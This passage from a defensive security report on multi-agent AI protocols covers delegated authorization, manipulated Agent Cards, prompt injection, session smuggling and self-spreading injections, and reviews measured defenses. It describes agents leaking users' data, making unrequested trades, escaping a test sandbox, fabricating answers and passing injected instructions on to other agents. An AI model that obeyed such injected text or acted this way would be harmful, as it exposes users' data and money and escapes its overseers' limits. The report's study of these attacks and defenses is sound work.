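The airline can now compare the user in the token with the owner of QX7R2M, so the stranger's request fails. The airline's log also shows that a program made the change on a person's behalf.

The method has several limits. The exchange narrows the permission only if the server's rules require it. A stolen token works until it expires, unless it is tied to a secret key that its rightful holder has to use. The nested names are mostly a record, because the standard has services apply their rules only to the user and the current agent, and treat earlier agents as information. Darinor describes the result as a chain that nobody enforces yet, and WorkOS, which sells login software, says that NIST regards chains of several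 agents as an open question.

The biggest limit is that everyone who receives the token has to trust the server that issued it. One company can arrange this for its own agents, but an assistant, a flight company and an airline usually can't. AGNTCY describes the usual substitute, which is to register each agent with each partner and manage a shared secret for every pair.

### Signed chains and spending limits

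A signed chain of delegation avoids the shared server. The user signs a statement that the assistant may buy one return ticket to Lisbon for at most $600. The assistant signs a second statement that lets the flight company buy the ticket for at most $580. The airline checks both signatures and confirms that the second permission is no broader than the first.

DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes signed credentials for this kind of purpose, because agents have no standard way to prove on whose authority they act. The A2A project's experimental *OID4VP In-Task Authorization Extension* lets a remote agent request such credentials from its client during a task. But a signature proves only who signed, so the airline still has to decide whether it trusts the signer, and it needs a way to learn whether the user has withdrawn the grant.

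Limits on amounts are hard to enforce across several agents because each agent can stay within its own limit while the group exceeds the total. *OAuth2.0 Ext. for Multi-Agent Collab* (2026), an Internet-Draft (a working document that anyone may submit to the IETF), defines a maximum permission for a group of agents and requires that no member's permission be broader. It limits operations and the number of accesses, not money, but the same rule applied to money would have this problem. If the user allows $1,500 for the trip and the flight and hotel agents each get a $1,500 limit, neither agent's limit exceeds the group's, yet together they could spend $3,000.

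The assistant could divide the budget into $900 for the flight and $600 for the hotel. This is simple, but it blocks a $950 flight even when the hotel costs only $300. Alternatively, one server could count the total, but both companies would then have to check with it before every charge.

A token that expires after ten minutes does little harm if it leaks, but an instruction like "book it if the price drops below $600 this week" needs permission that lasts for days. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (2025), a whitepaper from the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, lists such lasting authority among its use cases. A sensible arrangement is for the server to store the week-long permission and issue a short-lived token only when the agent needs one. The user can then withdraw the permission at any time, and the next request for a token will fail.

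No token can show that the user will like the result. The 7:10 am flight would pass every check because it costs less than $600 and goes to the right city. AGNTCY makes the same point about showing an approver both the original goal and the requested action. The goal helps the approver decide, but services further down the chain cannot test a request against it because it is free text.

Narrow permissions also don't stop an agent that bypasses them. AGNTCY begins its argument for narrower permissions with an OpenAI security evaluation in which agents, told to solve a benchmark, exploited an unknown software flaw to escape their test environment and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The example is weak support for that argument because the agents escaped through the flaw, not through a permission they had been granted.

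### Which proposals are in use

Standards for agents mostly reuse older ones. The IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026) defines the Agent Identity Management System (AIMS), a model that combines OAuth with existing ways of identifying programs. It requires that the user delegate authority to the agent and that the audit trail record the delegation. *Workload Authorization Grant* (2026), a draft by Carleton, Steele and co-authors, some of them at Anthropic and OpenAI, would let a service accept any agent from a platform it trusts without setting up each agent separately. It covers only agents that act on their own behalf.

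Two unrelated drafts share the name AAuth, as Flanagan (2026) reports in *Do We Need New Protocols, or Better Architecture?* Hardt's *AAuth Protocol* (2026) defines a new protocol with four ways for an agent to gain access to a resource. The OpenID Foundation is using this draft as an input. The other draft, by Rosenberg and White, would extend OAuth.

| Proposal | Identifies the program | Identifies the person | Expresses the permission | Status |
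|---|---|---|---|---|
| OAuth token exchange | yes | yes | yes, as far as the server's rules go | standard, but most agent systems don't use it, according to Darinor |
| Client ID Metadata Documents, in which a program's identifier is a web address | yes | no | no | draft, which MCP already recommends |
| *Workload Authorization Grant* | yes | no | left to each service | draft with no formal standing |
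| AIMS | yes | yes | yes, through OAuth | draft in an IETF working group |
| AGNTCY Identity | yes | no | which tools a program may use | released |

AGNTCY's software can already require a person's approval before an agent uses a certain tool. It does not yet issue permissions tied to a single A2A task, and AGNTCY's example of such a permission is only an illustration. AGNTCY presents its design through a worked example and gives no measurements of how many wrong actions the design prevents or how much delay it adds.

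Better identification can also harm the user. Flanagan imagines a traveler who asks for a flight that accommodates a medical condition, stays under a price limit and lets them attend a job interview without their employer finding out. No single company needs all of this information. If every token in the chain contained the same identifier for the traveler, the flight company, the hotel and the airline could match their records and reconstruct much of it. An authorization server can reduce this risk by giving each company a different identifier for the traveler.

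Consumer assistants will probably be the last to benefit. A business can issue identities to its own agents, but a company selling flights has no control over a stranger's assistant. NIST notes that the company may not be able to tell the assistant from a person when the two share a password. The FIDO Alliance, which develops alternatives to passwords, is in the early stages of work on agent credentials tied to a user's identity. NIST's demonstration project leaves out external agents from untrusted sources for now, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells' *Shaping the future of AI security*.

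## Manipulated descriptions and conversations: attacks between agents

A flight agent can have a valid login, a narrow token and the user's approval and still mislead the assistant with what it writes. The assistant's model receives its maker's instructions, the user's request, the Agent Card and the flight agent's messages as one stretch of text. Labels can mark who wrote each part, but the model has to interpret the labels too, so it may still follow a sentence in a fare description as a command. Text that a model receives as data but follows as an instruction is called a prompt injection.

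Databases once had a similar weakness, and programmers largely fixed it by sending commands and data separately. Language models have no equally reliable way to separate the two. *AgentWorm* (2026) describes how, as a result, agents in shared channels can't distinguish their owner's instructions from those of any other participant.

In the Lisbon trip example, the assistant receives text from other companies when it reads their agents' cards and when those agents ask questions or return results.

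### Manipulated Agent Cards

An attack using a manipulated card can succeed before the assistant sends the company any messages. The attacker can register a domain and publish a card there, or break into a real company's site and replace its card. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues scanned the web for cards and sorted the possible manipulations into ten types in three groups.

| Aim | Types | How it might look on the trip |
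|---|---|---|
| Steer the choice of agent | instructions to the assistant's model, unsupported claims of quality, instructions to a program that checks cards | a flight agent's description boasts an accuracy rate that nobody can verify |
| Misstate abilities | false skills, harmless skills that are dangerous together, skills that don't fit the agent's purpose | one skill reads a traveler's saved profile and another emails documents |
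| Hide from checks | look-alike characters, long filler text, misleading addresses, missing or contradictory fields | the booking address differs from a real airline's by one letter |

Steering is the hardest group to judge because it looks like advertising. One real card for a cryptocurrency analysis agent included a request for preferential treatment among ordinary marketing claims. Fixed rules rated the card only suspicious, while language models that judged its meaning rated it malicious.

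SecCard, a checker built by Guirao Aguilera and colleagues, first uses ordinary code to confirm that an agent's card has all its mandatory fields. Fixed rules then look for warning signs, such as invisible characters or addresses on a private network, and add up a score. Separately, a language model judges whether the card's text is benign, suspicious or malicious. The model has no tools or memory, so a manipulative card can get a wrong verdict from it but can't make it do anything else.

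The study compared nine judging models on three sets of cards. For the first set, the researchers took 60 benign cards from the web and made ten manipulated versions of each. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote the second set, 260 synthetic cards, all manipulated. The third set was the 310 cards from the scan. Human annotators had labeled 28 of these suspicious or malicious. The table shows six of the nine models.

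| Judging model | Altered cards caught | False alarms | Synthetic cards caught | Real suspect cards caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 97.0% | 1.7% | 92.3% | 89.3% | 5.0% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite | 92.3% | 6.7% | 86.5% | 100% | 28.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 91.0% | 5.0% | 81.5% | 96.4% | 25.9% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.0% | 15.0% | 81.9% | 100% | 45.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 68.8% | 0% | 70.8% | 82.1% | 0.7% |
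| Mistral Nemo | 33.7% | 5.0% | 25.8% | 96.4% | 14.9% |

The best result caught 97.0% with 1.7% false alarms, but that false-alarm rate is imprecise because it represents one card out of 60. The 282 benign cards from the scan give a better estimate. GPT-5.5 flagged 14 of them, about 5%, along with 25 of the 28 suspect cards, so more than a third of its alarms were false. An assistant that automatically refused every flagged card would turn away some honest hotels, and with Claude Opus 4.8 as the judge it would turn away a quarter of the honest hotels.

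On the synthetic cards, judge models given the same instructions caught between 25.8% and 92.3% of the manipulations. The three weakest were small open models that the researchers ran on their own graphics card, a setup a developer might choose to save money.

Checking a card took between 1.1 and 16.9 seconds, and about 4.5 seconds with GPT-5.5. A traveler would rarely notice the delay, since the assistant can check a card once and store the result, but it has to repeat the check when the card changes. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, warns that an agent can earn trust with a harmless card and replace it later.

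The experiment measured whether a judge recognized manipulated text, not how often the same cards would have fooled an assistant. Guirao Aguilera and colleagues leave attackers who adapt their cards over time to future work.

### What a signature on a card proves

To sign a card, the flight company uses a secret key to compute a signature from the card's contents. Anyone with the matching public key can verify the signature, and verification fails if even one letter of the card has changed. A valid signature therefore proves that the holder of the secret key signed exactly this card. If a registry replaced the company's booking address, the assistant would notice when it checked the signature.

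The signature does not prove that the card's claims are true. A swindler can sign a card full of false claims with their own key, and the verification will succeed. An attacker who breaks into an honest company and gets its key may be able to do the same.

A2A has supported signed cards since version 0.3 but doesn't enforce them, as the security company Semgrep's *A Security Engineer's Guide to the A2A Protocol* points out, and optional protections are often missing where they would have helped. *Security Analysis of Agentic AI Communication Protocols* (2025) found a similar problem in ACP, whose flexibility led to integrity failures and data leaks in tests with non-strict settings.

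Signatures are most useful against impostors. Li, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *A2ASecBench*, mixed a genuine card with near copies, each with one small change, and asked a model to pick one. Averaged over five models, including GPT-4o and Claude 4, the choice fell on a fake about 82% of the time. In a separate test, the share rose with the number of fakes:

| Fakes beside the genuine card | Fake chosen | Fake chosen by pure guessing |
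|---|---|---|
| 3 | 76% | 75% |
| 5 | 87% | 83% |
| 7 | 95% | 88% |

The last column shows how often someone picking cards at random would choose a fake, which is 75% because three of the four cards are fakes. The models did no better. That isn't surprising, because some of the fakes differed only in their release number, and nothing in the text of such a card marks it as false. A stronger model would have the same trouble, but a signature from a key the assistant already trusts would show which card is real.

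### Attacks inside a running conversation

An agent with an accurate card can still attack its client once the work has started. Unit 42 demonstrated this over A2A in October 2025, using a malicious research assistant that a user's financial assistant consulted for market news. Unit 42 calls the technique agent session smuggling because the remote agent slips extra requests in between the original question and the final answer.

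In one demonstration, the research assistant replied to the news request with a series of harmless-looking clarifying questions. By answering them, the financial assistant gradually disclosed its instructions, its list of tools and the user's whole earlier conversation, which included an investment portfolio. In the other, the research assistant got the financial assistant to use its trading tool to buy ten shares that the user had never asked for. The user received a normal news summary, and a typical chat app would have shown nothing else.

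Unit 42 staged both examples and gave no number of attempts or success rate, so they prove that the attack is possible but give little indication of how often it would work. Unit 42 also sells products against such attacks, but it said that it had found no flaw in A2A itself and had not seen the attack in use.

A2A is designed to let an agent pause to ask a question, so the protocol isn't at fault. A flight agent needs to ask about bags, and no field separates that question from "What is the most the user would pay?" The assistant may well know the answer, since the user mentioned $900 earlier in the chat. A rule that lets the assistant answer only from the user's own words would not stop it from revealing the $900 limit, because the user stated it. The assistant also has to consider whether the flight agent needs the fact to do its job.

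Unit 42 argued that MCP is less exposed because its servers usually handle isolated calls and don't run on language models. This difference has shrunk now that MCP servers can ask questions and keep long tasks going. MCP requires that users be able to review a form's answers, so a user who read the form would have seen the leak.

### Attacks outside the laboratory

Attackers have used prompt injection against working agents since then, in code repositories and on web pages.

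From February 21 to March 2, 2026, according to the security company StepSecurity, an attacker that called itself an autonomous agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 searched public code repositories for weak automation. One target was Datadog, which sells monitoring and security software. *When an AI agent came knocking*, by Datadog engineers Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, describes how the attacker filed two bug reports containing instructions meant for the Claude-based agent that sorts incoming reports. The sorting agent recognized both attempts, ignored them and did its usual job.

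The same attacker had more success that day against another Datadog repository, where it exploited an ordinary programming error to run its own code, then added a harmless change to a side branch. It got no further because the automation it had taken over lacked permission to alter the main code or approve changes, and had no access to important secrets.

Two refusals are weak evidence that the sorting agent is safe. Hamsen and colleagues quote Anthropic's own measurements, in which an attacker given 100 attempts had a 21.7% chance of at least one success against Claude Opus 4.6 and a 40.7% chance against Sonnet 4.5. Against the smaller Haiku 4.5, the chance was 58.4% after ten attempts. All three models now have newer versions, but these results explain why Datadog relied on narrow permissions as well as on the model.

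The second case, described in *I'll Just Call You* (Lisichkin, 2026) from the security company Pillar Security, is a weakness in Google's public repository for its Agent Development Kit. A low-privilege agent sorted proposed changes from anyone, while more powerful agents would start only for trusted people. However, the low-privilege agent posted its comments through an account that counted as trusted. In a copy of this setup, Lisichkin showed that an outsider's text could lead the low-privilege agent to start a more powerful one, which makes the low-privilege agent a confused deputy. An attacker could then have edited other people's comments and left a false trail of reviews.

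Lisichkin calls this the first practical case of one agent exploiting another in a production system, although nobody is known to have used it for harm. Google fixed the flaw but paid no reward, because a person would still have had to merge the malicious change. Security therefore depended heavily on that person's approval, which is a weaker safeguard if the comments and reviews they see are forged. Shortly after the first discovery, the repository gained new automation with the same kind of weakness, which could expose more valuable credentials.

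Criminals also target agents that can spend money. *Indirect Prompt Injection in Web Content Targets AI Agents* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that Zscaler, another security vendor, found websites with hidden text meant to make visiting AI agents send cryptocurrency payments. A flight agent that reads airline and review pages would be vulnerable to this technique, and it could pass whatever it picked up to the assistant in an ordinary A2A message.

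None of these three cases took place over A2A.

### Tests of whole systems

Attack success rates in this field are hard to compare. *SoK* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 197 works on the security of multi-agent systems, 44 of which mainly evaluate that security. Thirteen of the 44 compute an attack success rate, but they count different events. In 42 of the 44, the group of agents is fixed from the start, whereas A2A is meant for companies that may never have worked together.

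*A2ASecBench* is the most direct test of A2A. Li and colleagues adapted the project's own sample system to travel, health care and finance. In this system, one host agent passes requests to three remote agents. All the agents ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is now an old model. The researchers tried six attacks, then repeated four with Nvidia's NeMo Guardrails, a filter for AI applications, in place.

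| Attack | What counted as success | No filter | With filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike cards | a model picks a fake card | 82–83% | not tested |
| Hidden abilities | the system doesn't notice that an agent departs from its card | 100% | not tested |
| Flood of unfinished tasks | tasks waiting for input use up the system's capacity | 100% | 85–91% |
| Endless loop | agents pass work back and forth without a result | 100% | 66–73% |
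| Request for an internal address | a remote agent fetches internal data and returns it | 100% | 23–48% |
| Script in an artifact | an artifact with a test script reaches the client agent | 100% | 91–94% |

The 100% attack success rates mostly show that the sample software, which was written to teach developers the protocol, has no defenses at these points. The script test also counted an attack as successful once the artifact arrived, whether or not a browser would have run the script.

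Even an innocent user could cause the endless loop, for example by asking the assistant to adjust the flight to suit the hotel, then the hotel to suit the flight, and to continue until both are ideal. A language model may never stop on its own. As with endless questions, a limit on the number of rounds would end the loop, and a quota on paused tasks per client would prevent the flood.

The hidden-ability test also measured damage. One dishonest agent among honest ones lowered the system's score from 0.85 to 0.68 on normal travel tasks and from 0.87 to 0.60 on health care tasks. That agent made up its answers, and no other part of the system checked them.

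The filter did poorly partly because it sat between the user and the system, so it never saw the messages the agents sent one another. Other agent systems were no safer. Three of the attacks also worked every time on a system built with LangGraph, and all six worked at least 98% of the time on the Agent Network Protocol.

### Attacks that spread from agent to agent

Injected text can include an instruction to pass it on, and an agent that complies spreads the attack. *Share-Borne AI Virus* (2026) simulated groups of assistants that exchange documents and other files, and planted such text with three of them. At least one assistant adopted the text in 78% to 100% of runs, depending on the model. From the same starting points, the text reached nearly every assistant running DeepSeek-V4-Pro or GPT-OSS-120B, but never all of those running GPT-5.6 Luna. Of the assistants that adopted it, 96% to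 100% also sent files to the attacker.

Infections grew slowly, by about one agent every two time steps, because assistants could pass the text on only when they met. Agents also often kept the attacker's goal while rewording the instruction to spread it. A filter that searches for the original wording would miss those copies.

*Mind Viruses* (2026) studied ideas that agents persuade one another to adopt and repeat. Telling the agents that they were on a kind of social network, and so among strangers, lowered infection rates substantially. Giving them a coding task also helped, mainly because infected agents got absorbed in the work and forgot to pass the idea on. In many cases, the intended victim talked the infected agent out of the idea rather than adopting it.

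Attacks that spread between agents are more dangerous when they persist. In *AgentWorm*, once an agent stores a message in its own workspace files, it treats that message as a trusted instruction in every later session. Infected agents can also retry with different wording, so an agent that refuses once may comply later.

An infection has fewer ways to spread in the Lisbon trip than in these simulations. The flight and hotel agents don't share files or a chat room, and neither can write to the other, but the assistant talks to both. If it copied text from an infected hotel agent's reply into its request to the flight agent, it could spread the infection from one company's agent to the other's.

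### Defenses and what they achieve

In *Beyond Single-Model Injection*, Nandy (2026) tested four defenses together against 14 kinds of attack on a system of six agents. The share of successful injections fell from 31.2% to 4.2%. Unit 42 recommends several other defenses but gives no measurements for them.

| Defense | Measured effect | What can still get through |
|---|---|---|
| Only the tools each agent needs | Nandy: no agent gained extra privileges | misuse of tools the agent does need |
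| Signed messages with a record of their origin | Nandy: injection between agents down 91% | a dishonest company's own signed messages |
| Cleaning text as it enters and leaves an agent | Nandy: injection through tool results down 78% | wording the filter doesn't recognize |
| Watching for unusual traffic between agents | Nandy: 84% of cascading attacks caught | attacks that look like normal questions |
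| Approval on a separate channel | none | leaks that need no approval |
| Comparing the exchange with the original request | none | requests that stay on topic |
| Showing the exchange to the user | none | anything the user doesn't read |

A remaining rate of 4.2% is a large improvement, but it still means that about one attempt in 24 succeeds. If attempts were independent, an attacker who made 20 would have a 58% chance of at least one success (1 − 0.958²⁰). The results also come from a single system. Message signing probably works best inside one company, where the same people control all the keys. Between companies it has the same limit as signed cards, because a flight company can sign a misleading message as easily as an honest one.

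Least privilege, which means giving each agent only the access its job requires, is the best-supported defense. Nandy's experiment and the break-in at Datadog both point to it, and it doesn't rely on a model recognizing an attack. The financial assistant in Unit 42's demonstration could not have bought shares if its trading tool had been switched off while it was reading the news. Similarly, an assistant that books trips can search with tools that can't spend money and unlock payment only for the final step. The main drawbacks are that this takes developers' time and that the agent can no longer finish some tasks by itself.

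Unit 42 considers approval by a person the most effective defense for sensitive actions, provided the request appears somewhere the model can't influence, such as a fixed part of the app or a phone notification. Ordinary code should fill in the number of shares, the price and the account from the pending action itself, because an attacker may control what the model writes. Approval would have stopped the share purchase but not the leak of the user's history, because answering a question doesn't look like a sensitive action. People also stop reading approval requests when they see too many.

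The client records what the user asked for, compares the exchange with that request, and ends the session if the remote agent strays too far. A request to trade shares in the middle of a news summary is easy to detect, but a flight agent's question about the user's budget is harder to judge because it stays on the subject of flights. A strict setting would also interrupt legitimate changes, such as a hotel agent pointing out that the arrival date must be wrong.

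Showing the exchange to the user takes little effort and lets an alert user step in. But the leak in the first demonstration took up 17 rows of the assistant's log, and few travelers will read that many while waiting for a fare. A short notice that the flight company has asked for the user's earlier messages would probably help more than the full log.

Instructions to the model are the easiest defense to add, but a weak one. Li and colleagues recommend telling the host agent to reject internal addresses and strip out scripts. But in Nandy's system, four of the six agents (67%) overstepped their limits in at least one test despite such instructions. Li and colleagues' two rules work better as ordinary code, where injected text can't override them.

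These protections can make agents less useful to one another. *From Secure Agentic AI to Secure Agentic Web* (2026) cites work on a "multi-agent security tax", the loss of collaboration caused by a system's own security measures. For example, an assistant that distrusts every question from the flight agent will ask the user about bags it already knows about. It therefore makes sense to put the strictest checks on payments and private data and let fare searches run freely.

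Defenses also need a plan for recovering from successful attacks. Yang and colleagues found that researchers test recovery less directly than prevention and containment. Suppose a malicious hotel agent gets the assistant to store a note that the user always accepts room upgrades. Blocking the hotel agent the next day doesn't remove the note, and the assistant may later pass it to another hotel. The assistant's developers need a record of which agent supplied each stored fact so they can delete everything from the hotel agent, cancel any permissions it obtained, and check the bookings made in the meantime.
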